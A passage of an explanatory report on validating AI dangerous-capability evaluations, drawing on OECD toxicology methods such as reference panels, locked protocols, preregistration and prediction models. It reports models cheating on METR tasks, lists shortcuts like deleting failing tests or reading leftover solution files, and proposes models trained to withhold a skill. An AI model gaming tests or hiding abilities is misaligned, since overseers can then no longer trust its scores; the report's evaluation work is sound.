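A leaked task does more damage. If task C became public and later models memorised the answer, its difficulty on the new scale might fall to −0.5. The average difference would rise to 0.73, so the evaluators would overstate every new model's ability by 0.33 and its odds of success on any task by about 40%. They could avoid this by using the median difference, which would still be 0.4, or by dropping any shared task that has shifted much more than the others.

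About half of the tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) are unchanged from the previous version. METR went from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it changed the definitions of 40 others. That left about 115 that are the same for a model to solve, though 13 of these have new estimates of human time. METR's scale depends on human times, so it doesn't need these tasks to link the two versions, but an evaluator without human times would. Most of them would be of little use for comparing the strongest models, which solve nearly all the short tasks, and the old set had only 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

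### Joining tests that share no tasks

Evaluators can also link tests through models that have taken more than one. If GPT-5 has taken two benchmarks, its scores indicate which is harder and by how much. Evaluators can then compare a model that took only one with a model that took only the other. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks this way. The statistical approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper funded by Google DeepMind.

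The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds one term to the Rasch model:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. WeirdML has about the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but it works over a narrower range of capability because scores approach 0% or 100% sooner.

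Epoch fixes the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which in effect makes them its reference models. Both are closed, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its API in October 2025, so evaluators can no longer run it through the API on a new benchmark. The index still works without it, because other models' results connect new benchmarks to old ones. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, since a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how far the model is above or below the benchmark's level.

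A single scale also hides differences between models. In CAISI's July 2026 results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. The CTF-Archive gap could be due to chance, but the ExploitBench gap is too large for that, so a regulator worried about working attacks would learn more from ExploitBench than from a combined hacking score.

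### Nothing above the frontier

Toxicologists can put very strong poisons on a reference list because such poisons already exist. AI evaluators can't use a reference model stronger than any that exists, and the open models they can store lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that this gap had averaged four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. If the best open model scored 50% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a closed model 8 points ahead would score about 84%.

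Other estimates of the gap vary with the tests and models used. The table adds figures from CAISI and AISI, and a newer result on hacking from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | What it covers | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
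| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which fits CAISI's experience with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than that model on CAISI's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

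This matters most when an evaluator has to judge a new model that is stronger than all earlier ones. Her panel can show that the test works for weaker models, but the danger threshold may be higher than any of them can reach. Linking doesn't solve this problem, because a task's difficulty is estimated from the results of models that attempted it. If the best available model fails a task 10 times out of 10, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. In the Rasch model, the task's difficulty is then at least one unit above the model's ability, but it could be ten units above and the results would look the same. METR also has trouble at the top of its range, and its *February 2026 progress report* describes even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, about a month after METR announced the set.

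There are some partial remedies. Companies could agree to keep selected closed models running for evaluators after withdrawing them from sale, which would bring the panel closer to the frontier but not beyond it. Human experts could extend the panel beyond the frontier on tasks they still do better than models. Evaluators could also help a weaker model past the early stages of a test. On AISI's cyber range, for example, they could give the agent the credentials it would otherwise have to steal, so that it starts at a point a stronger agent would reach on its own. This would show whether the later steps work and whether the grader counts them correctly, but not how difficult a stronger agent would find them.

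### A panel that an evaluator could run now

A government institute could assemble a useful panel for a hacking test from already public models, one control and a few experts. The ECI scores are from Epoch's May 2026 figures. They measure general ability, so they are only a rough guide to hacking ability.

| Member | Purpose | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| A small open model from 2023 | Should fail almost everything | Not needed |
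| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | Weak reference | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Moderate reference | 146 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot, April 2026) | Strong reference | 152 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, 2026) | Epoch's top open model for hacking | Not in the May figures |
| A model trained to withhold a harmless programming skill | Checks elicitation | Not needed |
| Three or more human experts | Show that the hardest tasks are possible | Not needed |

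The institute would store the files, keep the settings constant and give evaluators access to the models under coded names. It would run each model many times beforehand to establish the acceptable range of scores. Suppose a panel model usually solves 36 to 44 of a test's 100 tasks, and one month it solves 25. The model has not changed, so the cause must be in the software, the settings, the grader or the tasks. An evaluator could look for the fault before scoring any new model.

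Under Epoch's formula, the weak, moderate and strong references should score about 28%, 56% and 79% on a test with the difficulty and slope of ARC-AGI. On a test like WeirdML they should score about 41%, 52% and 62%, which are close enough that a test with few tasks could rank them in the wrong order. If a hacking test still ranked them wrongly after many runs, the evaluators would have to find out whether the test was faulty or the models ranked differently in hacking than in general ability.

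The models' running costs would be modest. Ten attempts on AISI's range, each using the full budget of 100 million tokens, would cost at most about $3,500 at the prices CAISI lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hosting the models privately might cost more, and the experts' time certainly would, but validating a toxicity test costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The panel would show whether a test separates weak models from strong ones, whether evaluators who use the same setup get similar results, and whether the test has changed since its last use. With the withholding control, it would also indicate how well a team elicits hidden abilities. When evaluators write a new version of the test, they could run the panel on it as a form of catch-up validation.

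The panel would not show whether models that succeed on the test also succeed against real companies, unless somebody also tried the panel models against consenting companies. It would also be least informative about the newest closed models. If every panel model scored as expected and a new model scored far above GLM-5.3, an evaluator could reasonably conclude that the new model is better at the test. But she would not know how accurate the test is at that level, or whether the new model has passed a danger threshold that no reference model has reached.

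## What can take the place of a locked protocol?

A panel of reference models can reveal that a test has drifted only if evaluators run the test the same way each time. Toxicologists ensure this by fixing the protocol before the main validation study begins. AI evaluators could do the same, but a test of dangerous capabilities is meant to find the most a model can do, and the instructions that worked best for last year's model may not work best for this year's.

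### Why toxicologists lock the protocol

According to the OECD, toxicology laboratories can try several variations of a protocol during prevalidation, before any formal study, and pick the most effective and refine the rule for interpreting results. The study's managers then review the evidence and decide whether to run a formal study, send the method back for more development or abandon it. If the early results and the known biology are convincing enough, they can skip the formal study and go straight to an independent assessment. Once a formal study starts, the laboratories have to follow the protocol strictly.

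Locking the protocol makes disagreements easier to interpret. If three laboratories follow the same instructions and get different results, the instructions probably left something uncontrolled, as happened with the MCF-7 test. A locked protocol also stops people from trying several analyses and keeping the one that makes the test look best. The OECD wants the statistical methods and the amount of disagreement a valid test may show to be settled before the study starts, but it allows changes to the statistics once the data arrive because nobody can anticipate everything.

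A locked protocol can allow different doses for different chemicals. The OECD lists the procedure for selecting doses among the things a protocol should describe. A laboratory might, for example, start with a wide range of concentrations and narrow it to the range where the cells begin to respond. Two laboratories that follow this procedure should settle on similar doses for a chemical that neither has tested before. An AI evaluation could similarly fix the procedure for eliciting a model's abilities and let the prompt vary.

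### Why a fixed prompt would understate a new model

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual ways to improve a trained model's performance. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage it to plan, give it a command line or internet access, or have it produce several answers and choose the best. They can also build a harness that makes it refine its work in stages, or let several copies criticise one another. The paper cites research suggesting that such techniques can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

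How well each technique works depends on the model. A prompt that breaks a task into small steps may help a weak model but hinder a stronger one that plans better by itself. A token budget that was ample for a model that always got stuck early may cut off its successor halfway through an attack. A new model may also misread the instruction format or refuse a request that the old one accepted. Evaluators who kept the old setup would probably underestimate the new model's capabilities by an unknown amount.

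### What the lack of an agreed protocol cost in 2026

| Test and model | What differed | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | The harness | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| METR's time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol | The scoring of attempts in which the model cheated | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| METR's time horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 | The set of tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes or 5 hours 20 minutes |
| METR's time horizons, recent models | A correction to the calculation | Up to 20% lower |

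The two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because only the second harness uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text it can refer to while it works). OpenAI said that its model saturates the benchmark, which is true only of the higher score. Both scores are correct, but someone who sees only one will be misled about either how the model compares with others or what it can do.

METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ far more, with the highest at least 24 times the lowest. An invented example shows how scoring can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves the task honestly in three attempts, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. The last column gives the task length at which the model would succeed half the time if METR's curve had a slope of 0.8.

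| Cheating counts as | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10 | About 5.5 hours |
| Nothing (the evaluator drops the attempt) | 3 of 6 | 16 hours |
| Success | 7 of 10 | About 46 hours |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, although it may have just taken the easiest route. Dropping those attempts assumes that the model would have succeeded in them about as often as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR did not regard its figures for the model as robust, so a regulator who needed a single number would also have had to choose a scoring rule.

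The changes to METR's task suite were smaller. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11% when METR moved from its old tasks to Time Horizon 1.1 in January, though the model itself had not changed. In March METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's estimate from 320 minutes to 256, below its result on the old tasks, though the correction might have lowered the old result too.

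### Fixing the search instead of the prompt

Elicitation is partly trial and error, so the main danger is that evaluators will fool themselves. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any task in a set of 40, whatever the prompt. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on those tasks and reports the best result will report about 65% on average, and the extra 15 points are luck. If she tries 20 prompts on a new model but only two on an old one, the new model will look better even if it isn't.

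The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) offers a remedy. This is the group of government institutes that ran the joint testing exercises, and its guidance is for outside evaluators. It recommends dividing a test's tasks into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings
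- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over and which alone provides the reported score

In the example, the evaluator could still pick a prompt that scored well on the tuning set by luck, but that luck would not carry over to the evaluation set. According to the International Network, tuning and reporting on the same tasks is one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

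The split is hard to apply to the tests that matter most, because they are small. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, which would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. A model that solved 5 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks in each set usually matters more than the percentage of tasks. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a single cyber range, so it can't be split. Its evaluators would have to tune on other ranges and keep that one for the final runs.

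AISI has a checklist for other parts of the search. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and work through the known prompting techniques. They report what helped and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat unsuccessful attempts. The network similarly asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, and why. These records let an outsider judge how thoroughly the team searched, much as a toxicologist can see from a study report whether the doses were high enough.

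An evaluator also has to decide when to stop. A fixed budget of staff time and tokens is the simplest rule and is easy to check. But equal effort doesn't always draw out an equal share of two models' abilities, as these invented results show.

| Hours spent on elicitation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 42% | 37% |
| 20 | 45% | 46% |
| 40 | 46% | 57% |

After 20 hours, the evaluator would call the models equal. After 40, she would see that Model A has levelled off and Model B is still improving, so 57% is only a lower limit for Model B. A better rule would be to continue until doubling the effort adds less than, say, two points, or until a set maximum is reached. If the score is still rising at the maximum, the evaluator should report that. A score that levels off doesn't prove that the model can do no better, since a technique that nobody on the team thought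 of might raise it again.

The budget can also reflect who might misuse the model. AISI points out that attackers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. An evaluator could therefore report one score for a beginner using default settings and another for a well-funded team that builds its own harness.

Even with all this written down, two teams could follow the same procedure and get different scores. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. Evaluators could test whether the written procedure is enough for an inexperienced team by training a model to withhold a harmless skill and measuring how much of it each team recovers.

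### Numbering the versions

Evaluators who change a test can at least make the change visible. The International Network suggests version numbers like those of software, with the first digit for significant changes to the design, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. METR also numbers its suites, and it reported older models' results on both the old and new tasks. Those results show that Claude Opus 4.5's gain of 31 minutes came from the change in the test.

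To convert every old score, evaluators need to rerun several models spread across the range of ability, because the change may have affected weak and strong models differently. If some of those models are no longer available, the shared-task method in the previous section helps.

METR's experience also suggests that the kind of change doesn't reliably predict its effect. Under the network's scheme, a correction to the calculations would presumably count as a bug fix and get the smallest change in version number. Yet METR's correction moved some recent estimates by more than the new tasks moved the estimate for Opus 4.5. It would be safer to rerun the reference panel after every change and base the version number on how far the panel's scores move.

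If evaluators have kept the raw results, they can easily correct errors in the calculation by recalculating every old score, including those of withdrawn models. The network therefore asks evaluators to store complete logs together with the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all the settings. Changes to the tasks take more work because somebody has to run the models again.

### Deciding on the scoring before the results arrive

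For a problem like cheating, evaluators can set the scoring rule in advance. The International Network describes preregistration, in which a team documents, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of its report before it gets access to the model. Neither the team nor the model's developer can then choose a scoring rule because they like the result.

A preregistered rule on cheating should list the forbidden shortcuts, and the task instructions should mention them, because a model that nobody told to stay offline hasn't obviously cheated by searching for the answer. The network's other examples of cheating are deleting tests that fail and finding solution files left in the environment. The rule should also name the scoring choice used for the headline figure and say who decides whether an attempt was cheating. The network suggests using a language model to scan transcripts and checking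 a sample of its verdicts against human ones. The human checkers could work without knowing which model produced a transcript, as laboratories test coded chemicals without knowing what they are.

New models will find shortcuts that no one has listed. The OECD's allowance for unexpected data is a sensible precedent for handling them. The team could keep its registered headline figure, add a category for the unforeseen shortcut, and show the score with those attempts counted as failures and as successes. If both figures are on the same side of the danger threshold, the dispute over how to count the attempts doesn't matter. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range from 11.3 to over 270 hours is so wide that it probably would matter, and the evaluators would need to close off the shortcuts and run the tasks again.

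### Fixing the essentials and letting the rest vary

In toxicology, several companies may sell skin models that differ in their cells and culture methods but test for the same kind of damage. The OECD allows these differences as long as a similar method meets the performance standards of the validated one.

Besides the reference chemicals and the targets for accuracy and reliability, these standards list essential components. They are the structural, functional and procedural features that a similar test must share with the validated one, including critical details and quality controls. A developer can choose everything else. For a test of attacks on company networks, the standard might look like this:

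| Element | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Essential components | The agent starts without login details and has to chain many steps; a program checks the state of the machines; nobody has tuned the setup on the network used for the final score |
| Reference items | A stored panel of models, and one trained to withhold a harmless skill |
| Accuracy and reliability | The test ranks the panel correctly; the team recovers a set share of the withheld skill; two evaluators usually reach the same decision |
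| Free to vary | Prompt, tools, management of the model's memory, agent software |

With a standard of this kind, evaluators could build a new harness for each new model and show within a few days that it still does its job. The OECD has a similar provision for changes to an approved method. It decides case by case, based on the number and nature of the changes, whether a modified method needs a full validation or only a limited check against the performance standards. Major changes need a new independent review.

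The OECD's treatment of patented methods would also suit harnesses that rely on a company's own technology. The OECD does not currently write Test Guidelines that require a unique instrument or process owned by a patent holder, partly to avoid giving a company a monopoly. As one option, it describes a guideline that would give a generic description, refer to the patented version and set performance standards that any other version has to meet. An AI standard could likewise describe what context management has to do without requiring OpenAI's features. But if a company's features work only with its own models, evaluators can't check the harness in the usual way, by running the stored panel on it.

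The main difficulty is knowing which parts of a test are essential. Toxicologists can often work this out from the biology; a test for skin corrosion, for example, needs a working skin barrier. AI evaluators have to learn it from experiments. In Seah and colleagues' hacking results, small changes to the setup hardly mattered. Someone who based a standard on those results might have left memory management free to vary, and then compared scores as far apart as GPT-6 Astra's two on ARC-AGI-3.

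### What the official guidance asks for

The main official US text on running AI tests is AI 800-2, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers automated benchmarks, in which software or another model grades the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

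The draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It gives evaluators principles for designing their own protocols rather than prescribing one. These principles are comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation, NIST's term for elicitation. The trade journalist Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST's centre for AI testing treats internet access as an especially important choice, because models can look up the answers. The centre also wants evaluators to report their uncertainty and not to generalise beyond what a benchmark covers.

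The comparability and optimisation principles conflict, and the International Network, which built on the NIST draft, offers the clearest way to resolve this. Answers should always be scored with the same criteria and graders for every model. How far to standardise the prompts and settings that produce the answers depends on the purpose. Someone testing whether one prompt suits a model better than another should hold the settings constant, while someone asking what a model is capable of should adapt them. For toxicologists, this would be like fixing the measurement and letting the dose vary.

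Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft takes variation too lightly. In more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 leading models, agents often coped with technical faults but failed when the same request was reworded. A score from a single fixed prompt would therefore partly reflect how well the model handles that wording. The comment recommends running every task several times (the researchers used five) and deliberately varying the wording, data formats and conditions. It asks NIST to make this a fifth design principle, since the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. A protocol could accommodate this by fixing a set of ten equivalent prompts instead of one.

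AI 800-2 still has far less standing than an OECD Test Guideline. The International Network's own guidance, published in July, still referred readers to the January draft. That guidance leaves out tests of AI agents and studies of human uplift, so it doesn't fully cover a cyber range or a trial like Hong and colleagues', though it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

NIST has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of evaluation. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme from July in which developers submit models and NIST runs them on hidden data with common metrics and scoring. This locks much of the protocol and keeps the questions out of training data, but the initial tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. In August, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST published a draft method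 for organisations to build tailored evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift, published in November and open for comment until 22 February. SI is short for super intelligence, a term NIST's AI centre has also added to its name, changing from CAISI to CAISSI in the autumn, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October.

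### A standard score and a best-effort score

The ARC Prize Foundation published one score for comparability and another for full elicitation, so it did not have to choose between them. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could do the same, reporting one score from a harness that stays the same for every model and another from the best setup they can find within their budget.

Evaluators would use the standard score to rank models and track their progress, and the best-effort score to compare a model with a danger threshold. They could also use the gap between the two scores. If the gap has been about 5 points for most models and is 37 for a new one, either the standard harness is out of date or the new model depends unusually heavily on its setup, and evaluators should find out which.

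Best-effort scores call for caution because other people can't easily reproduce them, they go out of date as techniques improve, and they give only a lower limit on what a model can do. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind AI evaluations and argues that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified. It proposes that regulators make developers state and defend these assumptions, and halt development where the defence is inadequate. Applying this strictly today would stop a great deal of development, but requiring developers only to state the elicitation assumption would add little work.

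Publishing two numbers also lets people quote whichever suits them. A company wants a high score on a benchmark of general intelligence and will work hard on the harness. On a test of biological weapons knowledge, a high score could bring expensive safeguards or a delayed release, so the company has less reason to try. This is a strong reason for someone other than the developer to produce the best-effort score for dangerous capabilities, or at least to check the records of the search.

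Running everything twice takes a lot of resources, but evaluators don't always need both scores. If a model crosses the danger threshold with the standard harness, and the graders have confirmed that it did the work, a better setup won't change the decision. Evaluators need to search for a better setup only when the standard score is below the threshold and someone wants to conclude from it that the model is safe.

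## What can take the place of a prediction model?

Even a carefully run AI evaluation produces a score that someone has to interpret. Toxicologists have the same problem with readings from cell cultures, and they address it by writing down a prediction model, a rule that converts a reading into a predicted effect. AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they still rely mostly on judgement to decide whether a score means a model has crossed one.

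### The four parts

According to the OECD, a prediction model contains:

1. the specific purpose of the test
2. all the results that the test could give
3. an algorithm that converts each result into a prediction of the toxic effect
4. the accuracy of those predictions, such as the rates of false positives and false negatives

The algorithm can be as simple as a cut-off, but it is easy to overlook borderline readings. If the rule doesn't cover them, the staff have to improvise when they get one.

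Some tests don't need all four parts of a prediction model. When a laboratory observes the harm itself, as in many animal studies, the OECD asks only for clear criteria for calling a result positive, negative or equivocal. By the same reasoning, evaluators who watch an AI model attack a consenting company need only a definition of a successful break-in. Evaluators who ask an AI model questions about viruses are much further from observing the harm, so they need the whole prediction model. A 2004 workshop in Berlin did not reach agreement on which kinds of toxicity tests need a prediction model.

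### Two out of three

The OECD's *Guideline on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2023) gives an example that combines three laboratory tests to predict whether a chemical can cause a skin allergy. The allergy starts when the chemical binds to proteins in the skin. Skin cells then react, and so do dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system. Each test covers one of these events.

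| Event | Test | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical binds to proteins | Mix it with two short protein fragments | It uses up more than 6.38% of them on average |
| Skin cells react | Add it to skin cells that carry a light-producing gene | The gene's activity rises to more than 1.5 times normal |
| Dendritic cells react | Add it to a line of human immune cells | One surface marker exceeds 1.5 times normal, or another exceeds twice normal |

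The laboratory runs any two of the three tests. If they agree, their shared result is the prediction. If they disagree, the laboratory runs the third test, and the majority result is the prediction. This stage requires no expert judgement.

The rule also covers readings close to a cut-off, which might fall on the other side if the laboratory repeated the test. For the protein test, the borderline range is 4.95% to 8.32%. When one test gives a borderline result, the other two must clearly agree with each other, or the prediction is "inconclusive". The rule also takes account of the limits of the applicability domain. It gives less weight to a negative result from the immune-cell test for chemicals that dissolve much better in fat than in water, because that test tends to miss allergens of this kind.

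The accuracy comes from comparing the rule's predictions for 168 chemicals with results from the local lymph node assay, the mouse test for skin allergy.

| Prediction | Allergens in mice | Harmless in mice |
|---|---|---|
| Allergen | 89 | 4 |
| Harmless | 19 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 27 | 7 |

The OECD reports a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 85%, but these figures exclude the inconclusive chemicals, which are a fifth of the total. Of all 135 allergens, the rule positively identifies only 89, or 66%. Whether that matters depends on what a regulator does with an inconclusive result. If she asks for more evidence, she loses some time but does not let an allergen through.

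The OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) also compares the rule with tests on human volunteers. On 55 chemicals, the rule had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 88%. The mouse test, on 56 chemicals, had a sensitivity of 94% but a specificity of only 22%, so it flagged most of the chemicals harmless to people.

These specificity figures are uncertain. Only 11 chemicals in the human data were harmless, and the reported 88% corresponds to 7 out of 8, which is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from 53% to 98%. The mouse data are better, with 33 harmless chemicals, but the OECD warns that the specificity is still less certain than the sensitivity. When its experts relaxed their criteria for counting a chemical as harmless, the specificity fell markedly. A user of the rule therefore knows both the error rates and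 how uncertain they are.

### What AI companies have written down

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each kind of severe risk. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open up new ones. In biology, for example, High means meaningfully helping a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

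Anthropic makes a similar distinction with its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. CB-1 concerns significant help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with a basic technical background, while CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. For AI research, Anthropic's criterion is a sustained twofold acceleration of progress.

| Part of a prediction model | Two out of three | OpenAI: High and Critical | Anthropic: CB-1 and CB-2 | Anthropic: twofold acceleration |
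|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify skin allergens | Decide on safeguards | Decide on safeguards | Decide on safeguards |
| All possible results | Allergen, harmless or inconclusive | Levels, but no fixed treatment of unclear evidence | Crossed or not, but no fixed treatment of unclear evidence | Crossed or not |
| Algorithm | Majority of three tests | Indicative scores, then expert judgement | Several kinds of evidence, then expert judgement | A number to reach, but no formula for getting there from test scores |
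| Accuracy | 82% and 85% against mouse data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

These thresholds all have a clear purpose. In some ways they are more ambitious than the OECD's rule, because they describe the harm itself rather than a proxy for it. But none has an error rate, or an algorithm that an outsider could apply to the same scores to check the company's conclusion.

The lack of a category for unclear evidence has already affected companies' decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent met the definition. Both decisions were cautious and probably sensible. In effect, both companies treated an inconclusive result as a positive one. A prediction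 model would include this rule in advance, along with how much doubt is enough to apply it.

The twofold criterion looks the most like a prediction model because it contains a number, but test scores are hard to convert into that number. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and an AI model makes that part ten times as fast. Their whole job then takes 64% as long, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Even instant coding would give less than 1.7. A model could therefore get a perfect score on coding tests without reaching the threshold, and a modest improvement in choosing experiments could matter more. To convert scores into an acceleration, Anthropic would need data on how researchers spend their time, which parts of the work each test covers, and how much progress there would have been without the model.

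### Why error rates are hard to state

To measure how often a test misses dangerous models, evaluators need models that they know to be dangerous, and there are very few. Suppose that a test catches all *n* of the known dangerous models. The highest miss rate *m* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies *(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05*, which gives:

*m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Known dangerous models, all caught | The true miss rate could be as high as |
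|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A test could catch all three of three known cases and still miss most dangerous models. If it missed one case, evaluators would need more known cases, 46 in total, to show that the miss rate is below 10%.

Toxicologists have enough cases to make this calculation useful. The OECD describes another approach to skin allergy, which adds up points from two laboratory tests and a computer prediction. Of the 38 chemicals that were strong allergens in mice, it classified none as harmless. By the formula, the true rate of this serious error is probably below 8%. That figure doesn't count milder errors, and the approach put 10 of the 38 in the weaker allergen category.

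For AI, the few known cases may also come from one company and share most of their training, in which case they provide less evidence than the formula assumes. It would also be circular for a company to classify a model as dangerous because of its test scores and then use that model to show that the tests detect danger.

Evaluators have plenty of harmless models, but most are too easy to classify. Any sensible test will clear a small model from 2020, so including fifty of them would produce a high specificity. A regulator wants to know how often the test wrongly flags a model that falls just short of being dangerous, and the easy models don't show that.

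Evaluators could get more data by predicting something less extreme. Nobody has 29 models known to enable biological attacks, but evaluators could probably find 29 that improve a novice's success at some harmless laboratory step or that break into at least one consenting company. They could also predict a quantity, such as the share of consenting companies that a model gets into, instead of a yes or no. Then every model they tested would help them estimate the rule's accuracy, including those far below the threshold. They would still have to assume that the relationship held for models stronger than any they had tested.

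### Using tests only to rule a danger out

Some tests are good at clearing models even though they can't identify dangerous ones. The OECD accepts toxicity tests that identify inactive substances but not active ones. Whether a success or a failure is more informative depends on whether the test is harder or easier than the harmful task. A model that passes a harder test can probably do the task, and one that fails an easier test probably can't.

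AISI's cyber range has no defenders, so a model that can't get past the first few steps, even after a serious effort at elicitation, is unlikely to take over a defended network by itself. The range tests only what a model can do alone and by technical means, so the conclusion is limited to that.

For a test used in this way, only the miss rate is crucial, because a false alarm just leads to more testing. Evaluators who can't measure the miss rate can reduce it by setting the cut-off low. If the weakest model known to have helped novices scored 60 on a virology test, they might clear only models that score below 40. Toxicologists use a similar margin when they divide a dose that caused no harm in animals by 100 to set a limit for people. The toxicologists' margin is easier to interpret, since a dose has a natural zero and nobody knows how much ability 20 points on a virology test represent.

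The approach also stops working as models improve. In 2025 the best models outscored experts on written virology tests, so those tests could no longer clear them. The tests couldn't show that the models were dangerous either, since Hong and colleagues found no significant rise in the number of novices who finished the laboratory tasks. Clearing tests are cheap and useful for weaker models, but evaluators need something else for the strongest ones.

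### Combining several tests by a fixed rule

AI companies already look at many tests before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. They could keep the tests and make the combination explicit, as toxicologists did for skin allergy. The choice of rule has a large effect. The three skin tests, compared with mouse data on nearly all the chemicals, have sensitivities of 70%, 71% and 81% and specificities of 85%, 70% and 67%. If their errors were independent, three simple rules would perform like this:

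| Rule | Allergens caught | Harmless chemicals cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test is enough | 98% | 40% |
| Two out of three | 83% | 84% |
| All three must be positive | 40% | 99% |

In practice, the two-out-of-three rule caught fewer allergens than this. When the OECD applied it to all 168 chemicals without treating borderline results as inconclusive, it caught 74% of the allergens and cleared 85% of the harmless chemicals. The protein test alone caught 70% and cleared 85%, so combining the tests helped only a little. Much of the improvement to 82% came from setting the borderline cases aside.

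The shortfall suggests that the tests tend to miss the same allergens. Some chemicals cause allergies only after air or enzymes in the skin change them, and most non-animal tests have little or no ability to reproduce this change. Of 29 such chemicals in the data, the protein test missed 7 and the skin-cell test missed 9, even after the OECD's experts excluded unclear results.

AI tests probably also share blind spots. Three written biology tests could all overestimate a model in the same way because none involves handling live cells, so a majority of the three would be hardly better than one. A written test, a trial with novices and an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model would be a better combination because their weaknesses differ. For dangerous capabilities, a company might reasonably choose a rule closer to "one positive test is enough" and accept more false alarms.

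Trying out such rules would take little effort. The OECD notes that developers can evaluate a sequence of tests by simulating its outcomes on existing data, as they have done for skin corrosion and eye irritation. An AI company that has kept its old results could apply each candidate rule to the results for every model it has released. It would then see which rules are obviously unworkable, but it couldn't tell which is the most accurate without data on real outcomes.

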